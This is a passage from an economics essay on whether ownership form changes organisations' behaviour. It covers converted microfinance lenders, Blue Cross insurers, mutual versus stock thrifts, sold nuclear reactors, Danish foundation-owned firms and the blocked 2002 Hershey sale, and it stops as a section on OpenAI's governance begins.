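| Interest and fees, as a share of loans | 39.5% | 33.6% | −3.9 points |
| Running costs, as a share of loans | 31.1% | 21.8% | −1.1 points |
| Average loan | $566 | $1,368 | Not estimated |
| Average loan, as a share of national income per person | 17% | 29% | Not estimated |
| Number of depositors | 8,241 | 53,117 | Not estimated |

The fall in interest rates may have little to do with ownership, though it should surprise people who feared that shareholders would charge poor borrowers more. Of the 66 lenders, 61 were subject to banking regulation, and some regulators cap interest rates or restrict fees. Larger loans also cost less to administer per dollar lent, so a lender can charge a lower rate on them.

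There was no control group, so the results depend on predictions of what would have happened without conversion. Across six alternative models, the estimated fall in interest rates ranges from 0.1 to 7.1 points, and the effect on running costs ranges from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2. The predictions for profit are harder to believe. The lenders' return on equity was about 16% in the year of conversion and 15% seven years later. Yet the estimated effect of conversion in that seventh year is a rise of 32 points, because the model predicts that the return would otherwise have dropped to −17%.

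A lender's average loan can grow without the lender serving fewer poor people. Researchers often treat larger loans as a sign that a lender has moved away from the poor, since richer people tend to borrow more. But suppose a charity that lends $300 each to 1,000 poor women becomes a bank, continues those loans and adds 500 shopkeepers who borrow $2,000 each. The average loan nearly triples to $867. The average can also rise because reliable customers qualify for larger loans, or because the lender now has enough money to offer them.

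Defenders of conversion call this mission expansion. D'Espallier and colleagues found that converted lenders grew by reaching more customers as well as by making larger loans, and that many could offer savings accounts for the first time. But a minority of lenders accounted for the increase in depositors, and the median lender still had only about 98 depositors after conversion. The lenders' loan portfolios grew by an average of 91% a year while they were charities and 48% a year after they converted, though fast growth is easier for a small lender.

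D'Espallier and colleagues had no data on women borrowers, whom many of these lenders set out to serve. They cite a 2008 study by Frank, which compared 25 converted lenders with 25 charities, and a larger 2014 study by Wagenaar, both of which found that the share of women fell after conversion. Frank also found that converted lenders gained more customers, so the number of women may still have risen. Like a change in average loan size, a fall in the share of women can't show whether anyone lost access.

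Some evidence suggests that legal form makes little difference. Mersland and Strøm compared 132 charities with 68 shareholder-owned lenders in 2008 and found that the charities were no more focused on social aims and the companies were no more commercial. The comparison has the usual selection problem, because many of the companies had never been charities.

### Before or after the conversion

The next table gives Dafny's year-by-year estimates of the change in premiums for the 47-state comparison, as a percentage of the average premium index. The baseline is the period more than three years before conversion.

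| Year | Plan had a large market share | Plan had a small market share |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before | −0.7% | −0.8% |
| Two years before | 0.2% | −2.1% |
| One year before | 2.2% | −3.5% |
| Year of conversion | 2.0% | −4.1% |
| One year after | 5.7% | −5.5% |
| Two years after | 8.5% | −5.8% |
| Three or more years after | 12.5% | −3.3% |

Only the last three figures for plans with a large market share are statistically distinguishable from zero. Premiums rose gradually after the conversion, and only where the insurer had market power. This fits the view that ownership changes a decision when the new owners stand to gain from the change.

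Insurers often changed their decisions about whom to cover before they converted. Abell Foundation's *Blue Cross Conversion* (2022) describes how CareFirst gradually backed away from its role as Maryland's insurer of last resort before it applied to convert. Its managers may have been preparing for a sale, much as a founder who expects to convert has less reason to protect quality beforehand. Competition is the more likely cause, because many plans that remained nonprofit did the same. By about 2000, according to *Governing*, only Michigan's plan was still an insurer of last resort. Maryland refused CareFirst's conversion in 2003, but staying nonprofit did not by itself restore that role.

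The lenders' interest rates began to fall about three years before conversion, when many lenders were probably already preparing for it. Loan sizes jumped in the year of conversion and the year after, as new money became available.

Most of these outcomes, such as premiums and interest rates, are visible to customers, so they don't test whether nonprofits protect hidden quality. The American Hospital Association (2019) quotes Dafny's view that research on quality and the selection of healthy customers is still essential. None of these studies measured how often insurers refused valid claims, which customers may discover only when they fall ill. D'Espallier and colleagues also didn't measure borrowers' incomes or debts, so their results can't show whether families that got larger loans ended up better off.

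## Savings banks and nuclear plants: ownership and rare, large losses

Savers can easily compare banks' interest rates, but they can hardly tell which bank is closer to failing. A bank that makes reckless property loans may report good profits for years before it collapses, and a nuclear plant with a dangerous flaw can run for decades without a serious accident. Researchers have studied whether ownership affects the risk of such rare, very large losses in both industries. American savings banks owned by their depositors failed much less often than those owned by shareholders. However, American nuclear reactors became no less safe when they passed to owners with more to gain from profit.

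### Two loans with the same average return

Shareholders with limited liability can lose no more than they put into a company. Suppose a bank has $100 to lend, of which $95 comes from government-insured deposits and $5 from shareholders. To keep the sums simple, the depositors earn no interest. A safe loan would repay $104 for certain. A risky loan would repay either $128 or $80, with equal chances, which also averages $104.

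| | Safe loan | Risky loan, good result | Risky loan, bad result | Risky loan, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repays | $104 | $128 | $80 | $104 |
| Depositors receive | $95 | $95 | $95 | $95 |
| Shareholders receive | $9 | $33 | $0 | $16.50 |
| Deposit insurer pays | $0 | $0 | $15 | $7.50 |

The risky loan is worth $7.50 more to the shareholders, and the insurer pays all of that. If the shareholders had put in $20 of the $100, they would receive $24 on average from either loan and gain nothing by choosing the risky one. The temptation is therefore greatest when a bank has little capital left.

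A mutual's depositors are also its owners. Sharma argues in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* that they have no reason to seek higher profits at the expense of deposits, since they would be taking money from themselves. Deposit insurance weakens this argument, because insured depositors could also leave losses to the insurer. In practice, depositors have no shares to sell, receive no dividends and usually let the managers vote for them.

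The managers' own interests may explain more of a mutual's caution. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025) report in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* that researchers have long expected managers of mutuals to avoid risk, because they lose their jobs if the bank fails and own no shares that would gain value if a gamble succeeded. Nonprofit managers have the same soft incentives, with similar drawbacks.

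### American savings and loans

Savings and loan associations, savings banks and cooperative banks, together known as thrifts, traditionally took deposits and lent the money for homes. When interest rates rose sharply in the early 1980s, many thrifts had to pay more on their deposits than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. The government responded by letting them make business loans and invest directly in property. It also lowered their capital requirements and relaxed their accounting rules. Many thrifts then had insured deposits, little capital and new ways to gamble, like the bank in the example.

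Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that profits varied more at shareholder-owned (stock) thrifts than at mutual thrifts between 1982 and 1988. Esty also found that conversion from mutual to stock ownership was associated with more investment in risky assets and more variable profits.

Esty's *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997) follows two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One converted to stock ownership and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It made large payments to its controlling shareholders before it eventually failed. A single pair can't show how common this was, but the order of events is what we would expect from the example.

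Variable profits are only a sign of risk, so evidence on actual losses is more valuable. *Mutual-to-Stock Conversions by New England Savings Banks* (1992) found that savings banks that converted to stock ownership took greater risks than mutuals, lost more and failed at a higher rate. The converted banks had plenty of capital after selling their shares, so having little to lose can't fully explain their owners' behaviour. Simons (1992) suggests another possible reason, that conversion brings managers' incentives closer to those of shareholders and so leads them to choose more profitable but riskier investments.

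Balla and colleagues studied the next crisis, using a sample of 1,160 thrifts that had less than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2006, shortly before house prices collapsed. By the end of 2013, 2.3% of the mutuals (about 17 of 743) and 11.5% of the stock thrifts (about 48 of 417) had failed.

Part of the difference came from things other than ownership, such as how badly the local economy suffered. After adjusting for these, Balla and colleagues estimate that a thrift with average characteristics had a 2.5% chance of failing, which would rise to 4.4% if every thrift belonged to shareholders. The adjusted difference is much smaller than the raw one, but still large compared with the 2.5% risk.

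The adjustment may also remove some of the effect of ownership. Balla and colleagues held constant heavy lending to builders and land developers, the only kind of lending that predicted failure. But owners and managers decide how much to lend to developers. Between 2001 and 2006, the share of assets in such loans rose by about 1.8 percentage points less at mutuals than at stock thrifts, a considerable difference given that the typical thrift had only 3.6% of its assets in these loans. Mutuals also grew more slowly and relied less on deposits bought through brokers, and fewer of their home loans later went bad.

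### Capital, deregulation and bold managers

Converted thrifts may have made worse loans because they suddenly had more money to lend. Mutuals traditionally raised capital only by keeping their profits, whereas a conversion brings in a large sum at once. Savings banks that converted in Massachusetts raised about $1.1 billion in 1986 alone, enough to support a 17.5% increase in the state's banking assets. Managers who have to lend that much quickly may accept poor borrowers even if they don't want to gamble. This would fit the New England evidence better than the limited-liability argument does. Ownership would then affect lending through the money a conversion raises rather than through shareholders' desire for more risk.

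Some mutuals have sold a minority of shares to outsiders through a holding company while the depositors kept control. Balla and colleagues found 67 of these hybrids in their 2006 sample. The typical hybrid had less capital, faster growth and more lending to developers than the typical mutual, but was more cautious than the typical stock thrift in all three respects. Only one of the 67 failed. Outside shareholders bring capital and pressure for profit, so comparing hybrids with other thrifts doesn't separate their effects. The results suggest, though, that a thrift can take some outside capital without becoming as risky as a stock thrift.

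Deregulation is another possible cause, since many thrifts converted in the 1980s as the government was relaxing the rules. A thrift that took more risk after converting might have done so even if it had stayed a mutual. But the new rules applied to mutuals as well, so deregulation alone can't explain why stock thrifts took more risk than mutuals in the same years. Ownership and deregulation together explain the difference better, because shareholders who want their thrift to take more risk need rules that allow it.

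Selection is harder to rule out. Managers who already planned to expand into riskier business had the most to gain from converting, and their plans could explain both the conversion and what followed. Thrifts' reasons for converting also changed over time. Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox, in *Conversions and Capital of Mutual Thrifts*, describe how mutuals short of capital used conversions to raise it from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s. Later converts typically had plenty of capital already, and conversion moved part of it from members to insiders and outside investors.

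Conversion increased only some kinds of risk. Schrand and Unal (1998), in *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management*, found that thrifts that converted reduced their exposure to changes in interest rates. They argue that when a firm can bear only a limited amount of total risk, it cuts the risks that earn it nothing and takes more of those that earn a return. Anyone who studied only interest-rate risk, which had ruined many thrifts in the early 1980s, would have concluded that shareholders made thrifts safer.

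### Insurers and building societies

Insurers show a similar pattern to thrifts. Lamm-Tennant and Starks (1993), in *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures*, studied American property and liability insurers. They measured risk by how much an insurer's loss ratio, roughly its claims divided by its premiums, varied, and found more variation at stock insurers. Stock insurers also did relatively more of their business in riskier kinds of insurance and riskier states. Specialisation could explain this, with mutuals serving the steadier customers and leaving the rest to companies that can raise capital after a bad year.

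Born, Gentry and colleagues found in *Organizational Form and Insurance Company Performance* that stock insurers were more likely than mutuals to cut back in unprofitable situations between 1984 and 1991. Cutting back may protect the insurer from further losses, but it leaves customers looking for cover when it is hardest to find. Keeping an insurer safe and keeping its customers covered are different goals, and a mutual may be better at one than the other.

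Building societies are Britain's mutual mortgage lenders. Ten of them gave up mutual status between 1989 and 2000, and by early 2009 none was still an independent shareholder-owned bank. Several had disappeared through ordinary takeovers, which don't show how much risk they had taken. But the government nationalised Northern Rock in 2008 and took over Bradford & Bingley's mortgages later that year. Halifax had become part of HBOS, which also needed public money.

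The societies that stayed mutual did better as a group, but the Dunfermline failed in 2009 after losses on commercial property, and stronger societies absorbed several others in difficulty. British law requires building societies to get at least half their funding from members and to keep most of their lending in home loans. Northern Rock, which was free of those limits, had come to rely on financial markets that stopped lending to it in 2007. A shareholder-owned bank under the same limits might have survived, so the British record supports the limits as much as it supports mutual ownership.

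### Reactors under new owners

From the late 1990s, American utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some of the new owners were independent firms and others were unregulated subsidiaries of the same utilities. Shareholders generally owned both the utilities and the new owners, so the legal form stayed much the same, as in the private-equity purchases of nursing homes, but the owner's share of any saving changed. State regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs plus a fair return, so the utilities could pass much of the cost of a breakdown on to customers. The new owners bore that cost themselves and kept whatever they saved.

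Some policymakers had feared that safety would suffer when utilities sold reactors. To test this, Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at those they kept. The table gives results from an earlier version in her *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013). An "initiating event" is an unplanned shutdown or change in power. "Serious enforcement actions" are fines, orders and formal citations for significant violations, issued by the federal safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

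| Measure | Average per year | Change after sale | Change after sale, for a given output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | 0.86 per reactor | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | 0.07 per reactor | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | 0.44 per reactor | −35% | −42% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | 116 person-rems | −25% | −93% |
| Average exposure per worker | 0.15 rems | −18% | −69% |

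All five measures improved, but none of the changes in the third column is statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column adjusts for how much of the year each reactor runs, because a reactor that runs for longer has more chances to go wrong. In that column, only the changes in initiating events and enforcement actions are significant. The adjusted figures are a fair way to judge how well the new owners ran their plants, but the third column is more useful to people who live near a plant, because they care about the total number of accidents.

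The data therefore more strongly support the claim that safety did not worsen than the claim that it improved. For both initiating events and enforcement actions, an increase of more than about 6% is unlikely. Fires were so rare that the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of 77% to a rise of about 25%.

Selection seems less of a problem here than for thrifts. Whether a utility sold its reactors depended mainly on its state's electricity laws, and Hausman knew of no case in which a poor safety record had led to those laws. From 1996 to 1998, before any sales, the reactors that were later sold had safety records similar to those of the rest. But they ran at 70% of capacity, against 82% for the rest, because a few of them had long shutdowns. Enforcement actions against them had also been rising, so part of the later fall in those actions may have been a return to normal.

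### An idle plant, a resident inspector and a shared bill

An idle reactor is expensive for its owner. Running a reactor cost 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to figures Hausman cites, compared with 4.05 cents for a fossil-fuel plant. If the fossil-fuel plant sets the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 each day it is idle. A fire or broken pump that forces a shutdown therefore costs the reactor's owner far more than the repair. One of the buyers, Entergy, used the company jet to fly a specialist and his equipment between reactors to mend a generator.

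This incentive could also work against safety. Some maintenance requires the owner to shut the plant, and an owner who loses $450,000 a day during a shutdown may put it off. Hausman therefore thinks theory alone can't predict the effect of a sale. The NRC reduces the danger by stationing inspectors permanently at plants. It can also order an unsafe reactor to close, so an owner who skips a repair to avoid a week's shutdown risks a much longer one.

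Reactor owners also pay for each other's accidents. At the time of Hausman's study, each had to buy $375 million of insurance. If an accident cost more than that, all owners had to contribute up to about $112 million per reactor, or nearly $12 billion for all 104. They had another reason to watch each other after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they realised that an accident at one plant could close them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects reactors and spreads good practice. Utilities may have learned from the new owners through the institute and improved the reactors they kept. If so, Hausman's comparison understates the benefits of the sales.

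### Minor events and meltdowns

Hausman counted minor events because there were no meltdowns to count, and a clean record at about a hundred reactors is weak evidence about the risk of such a rare disaster. Her choice of measures is sensible because initiating events account for a large part of the known risk that a fault inside the plant will damage the reactor's core. They are also hard to conceal, because meters record how much electricity a reactor sends to the grid. Hausman also checked for concealment by looking at how often the NRC cited owners for withholding information or punishing workers who raised safety concerns. Both kinds of citation were less common after a sale, though they were too rare to show much.

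Minor events are a poor guide to dangers that don't interrupt production. Hausman mentions used-fuel storage and the plant's security against attack, and natural disasters are another example. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami came over the sea wall and knocked out the power that cooled the reactors. A higher wall would not have produced more electricity in the years before. An owner could neglect all of these dangers and still have an excellent record on breakdowns and fires.

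Thrifts fail often enough for researchers to test warning signs of this kind. Balla and colleagues found that thrifts with more bad loans and lower earnings in 2006 were more likely to fail later. The Z-score, a common measure of a bank's safety that compares its capital and average earnings with how much those earnings fluctuate, was less reliable. Mutuals had better scores than stock thrifts during the boom, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Balla and colleagues allowed for the many thrifts that had closed or merged by 2006. A researcher with only those adjusted scores might have concluded that ownership made no difference, just before stock thrifts began to fail at five times the rate of mutuals. There have been too few meltdowns to test whether the nuclear measures have the same weakness.

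### What the owner stands to lose

An organisation's legal form of ownership can stay the same while what its owners lose if it fails changes. Until 1989, the federal insurer for savings and loans helped nearly 70% of those that failed, often letting them stay open and their shareholders keep part of the value. The government then replaced the insurer with an agency that could only sell or close failed institutions. Rescues fell from 158 in 1988 to three in 1989 and none after that.

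Sharma found that stock thrifts responded to the reform by moving into safer assets, while mutuals changed little. Stock thrifts made about $1.1 billion in business loans and loans on blocks of flats, both risky. She estimates that they would have lent $3.6 billion if they had reacted like mutuals. However, they slightly increased their lending to developers, so they did not become more cautious in every way.

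Stock thrifts became more cautious when the rescues stopped, which would be hard to explain if they had been riskier only because bold managers chose that form. Owners' fear of losing their shares is a better explanation, but higher capital requirements, which the government introduced in 1989, may also have contributed. These applied to both forms of ownership but would have affected thrifts with little capital most. Sharma and Banerjee (2022), in *Risk-Shifting, Regulation, and Government Assistance*, found that the thrifts most likely to fail moved furthest towards safe assets, which is consistent with either explanation.

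Between 1863 and 1935, American regulators could make a failed bank's shareholders contribute money beyond their original investment. Esty (1998, *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*) found that between 1900 and 1915, banks under stricter versions of this rule held fewer risky assets. They were also less likely to take on more risk when their net worth fell, which is when gambling is most tempting. In the example with two loans, shareholders who had to pay the missing $15 would receive $9 on average from either loan, so they would have no reason to gamble, even though the form of ownership was the same.

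The evidence on inspection is less clear. Thrift regulators in the 1980s allowed generous accounting and kept insolvent firms open, whereas the NRC has inspectors on site, and the two industries' records fit the idea that close inspection prevents recklessness. But the industries differ in many other ways, and Hausman had no uninspected reactors for comparison. Between 2007 and 2013, 7.2% of thrifts overseen by the Office of Thrift Supervision failed, compared with 2.8% of other thrifts, but Balla and colleagues found no clear difference after adjusting for the thrifts' characteristics and the local economy. Mutual and stock thrifts followed the same regulations but failed at different rates, so inspection did not make ownership irrelevant.

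Limited liability alone can't explain why thrifts and reactors had such different results, because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of a disaster either. The government is responsible for damage beyond the owners' shared fund, much as the deposit insurer covers a bank's losses. The results differ because a risky property loan earns a bank more money for as long as the market rises, while much of the neglect that could lead to a meltdown first causes breakdowns and lost sales. Strong profit incentives therefore encourage risky lending but discourage neglect at a reactor. That protection weakens near the end of a plant's life, when the owner has little future income to lose and may decide that a safety repair is no longer worth the money.

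## Charities that control companies: Danish foundations and the Hershey Trust

Shareholders lost money when a thrift or a reactor failed, but the directors of a charity that controls a company have none of their own money at stake and can't keep any of the profit. Other investors can't outvote the charity, even if they own most of the shares. Standard theories of incentives predict that such a company will be badly run, and Denmark has enough of them to test this prediction.

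### Danish industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business. Typically, the business's founder gives the foundation his shares near the end of his life instead of selling them or leaving them to his children, and under Danish law he can't take them back. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that industrial foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. These include the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

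The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but has about 77% of the votes, because most of its shares carry ten times as many votes as those traded on the stock exchange. Outside investors receive most of the dividends. They can complain about the directors or sell their shares, but they can't replace a director without the foundation's agreement.

At most foundations, the directors choose their own successors. They receive a fixed fee and no shares or options in the company. The fee averaged about $13,600 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's comparison, a third of what directors of other listed companies earned. Their average age is 64, so most have little reason to try to impress a future employer.

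A foundation's charter sets out its purpose, which need not be charitable. Carlsbergfondet, the foundation that controls Carlsberg, notes that some foundations support the founder's descendants. Most give surplus profits to good causes, but the company often comes first. Under the Hempel Foundation's charter, for example, the directors must first secure the continuation and development of the Hempel companies, and then support charitable causes out of the profits.

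A government authority supervises the foundations. It can act if directors break the law or the charter, and it has occasionally reduced directors' fees that it thought excessive. But it can't intervene in business decisions, and it can remove directors only for gross violations, which don't include poor management or low profits. Private citizens generally can't sue, so nobody outside the foundation can remove directors who are honest but incompetent.

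### Normal profits without a profit motive

Foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others. Hansmann and Thomsen report that foundation-owned companies had an average return on equity of 14.5% between 1995 and 2002, compared with 12.4% at family-owned companies and 9.1% at companies with many small shareholders. Between 2003 and 2008 their average was 11.1%, compared with 12.7% for listed Danish companies. None of these differences is statistically significant. Studies of German and Swedish foundations found similar results.

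These averages may make foundation ownership look better than it is. Foreign companies often buy successful Danish firms, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the comparison, while foundations usually refuse to sell. A company that can't easily raise capital may also take on only its best projects, which raises its average return. Suppose it could invest $100 million at a return of 15% and another $100 million at 9%, and capital costs 6%. If it makes only the first investment, its average return is 15% instead of 12%, but it gives up $3 million a year in profit after the cost of capital. Smaller foundation-owned companies also tend to do worse than their competitors, while larger ones tend to do better.

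*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other Danish firms between 2003 and 2012. The table shows how the foundation-owned firms differed after adjustment for size, industry and profitability. The equity share is the proportion of a firm's assets paid for with owners' money and past profits rather than debt. The investment score runs from 0 to 1 and includes research and asset growth, among other measures.

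| Measure | Compared with all other firms | Compared with other large firms | Compared with family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | +11 points | +8 points | +6 points |
| Managers leaving per 100 firms each year | −7.0 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Investment score | +0.016 | −0.028 | +0.002 |

Foundation-owned firms clearly borrowed less. They also kept their managers for longer, although the difference from family firms is only borderline statistically significant. After a loss-making year, managers were about as likely to leave a foundation-owned firm as any other, and more likely to leave it than a family firm, so the longer tenures may not mean that foundations tolerate weak managers.

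The evidence on investment is less favourable. Thomsen and colleagues did not compare sales growth, but they found that large foundation-owned firms had a lower investment score than other large firms. The foundation-owned firms were cautious with debt, but there is little sign that they used their freedom from impatient shareholders to invest more.

Foundation-owned firms had about a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other firms. Much of this gap could arise because founders often hand over a company to a foundation when it is about 30 years old, so companies that failed earlier never had the chance to become foundation-owned. But among firms that reached 30, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by 60, compared with about 80% of the others. Firms bought by competitors are counted as having disappeared, along with bankrupt ones, so some of the difference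 may only reflect foundations' refusal to sell. Foundation-owned firms were not clearly less likely than family firms to close or be taken over.

Selection is a problem here too, because a founder who already runs his company cautiously may be more likely to choose a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues accept that this could explain part of their results. The researchers also have ties to the foundations they study. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the research project. Thomsen's professorship is named after the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and in January 2026 he and a colleague called for better laws for "Europe's quiet champions of responsible ownership" in a piece published with ECGI, a corporate governance research network. None of this shows that the numbers are wrong, but it would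 be reassuring if researchers without such ties reproduced them.

### The distance between two boards

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen think that many foundation directors pursue profit, despite gaining nothing from it, because they come to see themselves as the founder's heirs, responsible for keeping his company successful. Hansmann and Thomsen expect this to work best when there is "managerial distance", meaning that the directors look at the company from outside, as an owner would, instead of helping to run it.

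They measure it by giving a foundation one point for each of the following:

- No more than two of its directors sit on the company's board.
- Private outside investors own some of the company's shares.
- The company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- It has a different address from the company.
- Its charter includes a general charitable purpose.

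The maximum score is five, because a company's outside shares count as either private or listed. Among 110 companies between 2003 and 2008, return on assets was about 1.1 percentage points higher for each additional point, a large difference given that the average return was 5%.

The next table shows the average return for different degrees of overlap between the two boards.

| Share of the foundation's board drawn from the company's directors and executives | Share of observations | Return on assets |
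|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| 25% to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50% to 75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 75% to under 100% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

The average foundation board has six members, so in the most profitable group, one or two people typically sat on both the foundation's board and the company's. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this keeps the foundation informed while leaving most of its directors free to criticise the company's management. When the same people fill both boards, as they largely have at OpenAI since its 2025 restructuring, they have to supervise themselves.

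Profit may lead to distance as well as the other way round, because a profitable company can more easily list its shares or afford a separate office for its foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen don't claim that a company could double its profits by moving a few directors. They found that distance in 1998 predicted profit in 2003 to 2008, but that high profit in 1998 did not predict greater distance later, which supports their explanation that distance raises profit. But when they compared each company only with itself in other years, the estimated effect of a point of distance fell from 1.1 to about 0.06. Few foundations changed their structure in those five years, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. The link between distance and profit is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that one causes the other.

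A 1988 Danish law let mutual savings associations become shareholder companies controlled by a foundation, much like the American thrifts that sold a minority of their shares. It also required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Of the 17 associations that converted, only six survived until 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, which critics blamed partly on poor supervision by the foundations. In 2011 Denmark dropped the requirement and barred anyone from chairing both a bank and its foundation. The overlap between the boards may not have been the main cause of the failures, though. These banks had no famous founder whose legacy the directors might want to protect, and many other banks failed in the same crisis.

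### Profit for the charity or purpose in the business

The Danish studies measure whether companies made money, avoided debt and stayed in business. That is a fair test of a foundation whose founder wanted his company to outlive him, but it is little help in judging whether a charitable purpose changed how the company treated anyone else. For example, a foundation devoted to health might want its drug company to sell insulin more cheaply or test a new medicine for longer. To find out whether the company did so, researchers would have to compare its prices and clinical trials with those of its competitors.

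IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* argues that foundation ownership aligns a company's success with the well-being of communities and the environment. That may be true, but a company can publish good environmental and social policies without giving up a profitable product. Hansmann and Thomsen expected charitable foundations to press harder for profit, because higher profits would give them more to donate. Companies controlled by foundations with a general charitable purpose were slightly more profitable, but the difference was not significant after adjustment.

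Novo Nordisk's recent history fits Eldar and Ørberg's view that companies held for income behave much like their competitors. During 2025 its shares lost about half their value as the American company Eli Lilly overtook it in weight-loss drugs. The foundation wanted to replace more of the company's directors than the board would accept. In October 2025 the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had been the company's chief executive until 2016, took over as the company's chair. Nobody can vote the foundation out, yet it acted as quickly as an impatient investor would, and it did so to improve the company's commercial performance. It also put the same man at the head of both boards, which Denmark had forbidden its savings banks to do.

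### The attempt to sell Hershey

The Milton Hershey School Trust, in the United States, gives a clearer example of a charity's legal form changing a large business decision. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left most of his fortune in trust for a school he had founded for orphans, which now gives free board and education to children from poor families. In 2002 the trust held about a third of the Hershey Company's shares and 77% of the votes. Few American charities could have that much control, because a 1969 tax law generally limits private foundations to 20% of a company's voting shares.

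Hershey shares made up more than half of the trust's assets, so a bad decade for the company could have hurt the school. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they would sell control of the company to diversify. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them, arguing that a sale would harm the surrounding community. He obtained a preliminary injunction. In September the trustees abandoned the sale and rejected an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley.

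Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used an event study to estimate what this cost. In an event study, researchers predict a share's price movement on a given day from how the share usually moves with the stock market, then attribute any difference between the predicted and actual movement to that day's news.

Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65.00 after the trustees abandoned it. Klick and Sitkoff estimate from these movements that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The trust bore about $850 million of this loss, and other investors, who owned most of the shares, bore the rest. Capital Research Center, a think tank that monitors charities, describes the full $2.7 billion as the school's loss.

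### A town's company or a school's money

Klick and Sitkoff argue that politics cost the Hershey Trust a great deal of money. Milton Hershey set up the trust for poor children, who would have gained from a higher price and a safer mix of investments. The attorney general's intervention mainly benefited employees and residents, who, unlike future pupils, could vote for him.

Fisher argued in court that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. If a court accepted that as a general rule, an attorney general could redirect almost any charity towards whichever public he preferred. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls Fisher's handling of the case outrageous, but accepts that a trustee could reasonably have opposed the sale. It also points out that Milton Hershey had considered selling the company more than once, which makes it hard to argue that keeping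 it was part of his charitable purpose.

The opposing view is that Hershey built a town as well as a school, and that the trustees were about to damage the town to improve the trust's investment portfolio. Florida Trend quotes August Memmi, a local official, as saying that without the company "we lose a piece of our community". The attorney general also needed a judge to grant the injunction.

Share prices alone can't show that stopping the sale made society as a whole worse off, as Klick and Sitkoff claim. A buyer might have paid more because it could run Hershey better, which would be a real gain. But it might also have planned to close factories in Pennsylvania, in which case part of the shareholders' gain would have come at the expense of workers and the town. Klick and Sitkoff's $2.7 billion figure measures investors' losses without subtracting what residents kept.

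The price rise is also weak evidence that the trust had been running the company badly, because buyers usually pay well above the market price for control of even a well-managed company. Hansmann and Thomsen point out that Hershey's shares outperformed both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years surrounding the event. That answers the charge of mismanagement, but the trust could still have been richer if it had sold.

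Ownership form changed the decision about selling Hershey. If ordinary investors had held the trust's votes, the attorney general could not have used charity law to stop them, and Hershey would probably have a different owner today. But the trustees had wanted to sell, and the company stayed independent because of the state's power over charities.

### Supervision and diversification after 2002

Later in 2002 Pennsylvania changed its law for charities that control listed companies. Their trustees must now consider a company's special value to its community and notify the attorney general before selling control. But when the school's alumni association tried to challenge the trust's management, a court ruled that it had no right to sue, partly because Milton Hershey had not created the association.

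The attorney general therefore has great influence over the trust. In 2016, after an investigation, the trust agreed to limit its directors' terms and replace several of them. This was ordinary charity supervision, since an official can check how long directors have served and what they are paid. Stopping the sale required a judgement about what the charity was for, which is harder to verify and easier for a politician to distort. Denmark's authority could not have made that judgement, because it has no say in business decisions. It is less likely to sacrifice a charity's interests to win votes, but it would also do little to help a town like Hershey unless the foundation's charter protected the town.

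Control also exposes a charity to risk. If half of a charity's money is in one company and the shares lose half their value, as Novo Nordisk's did in 2025, the charity loses a quarter of its wealth. Shares with extra votes reduce this risk, because they let a charity sell much of its stake and keep control. But outside investors then own more of the company and still have little say in how it is run.

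The Hershey Trust has kept control. In 2016 the food company Mondelez offered about $23 billion for Hershey, nearly twice Wrigley's 2002 offer, but Hershey's board rejected it and Mondelez withdrew. American share prices in general had more than doubled between the two offers, so the higher price isn't evidence that the trust was right to keep its shares in 2002. Mondelez approached Hershey again in December 2024, and the trust reportedly turned it down because the price was too low.

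## OpenAI: nonprofit control from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit laboratory, and a nonprofit still appoints the directors of the company it has become. Like Hershey's trustees, its directors planned to give up control of the business, and state attorneys general opposed them. OpenAI changed its ownership form in 2019 and again in 2025, so it can be compared with its earlier self. The comparison is rough because the technology, the directors and the money at stake also changed.

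### The laboratory without investors

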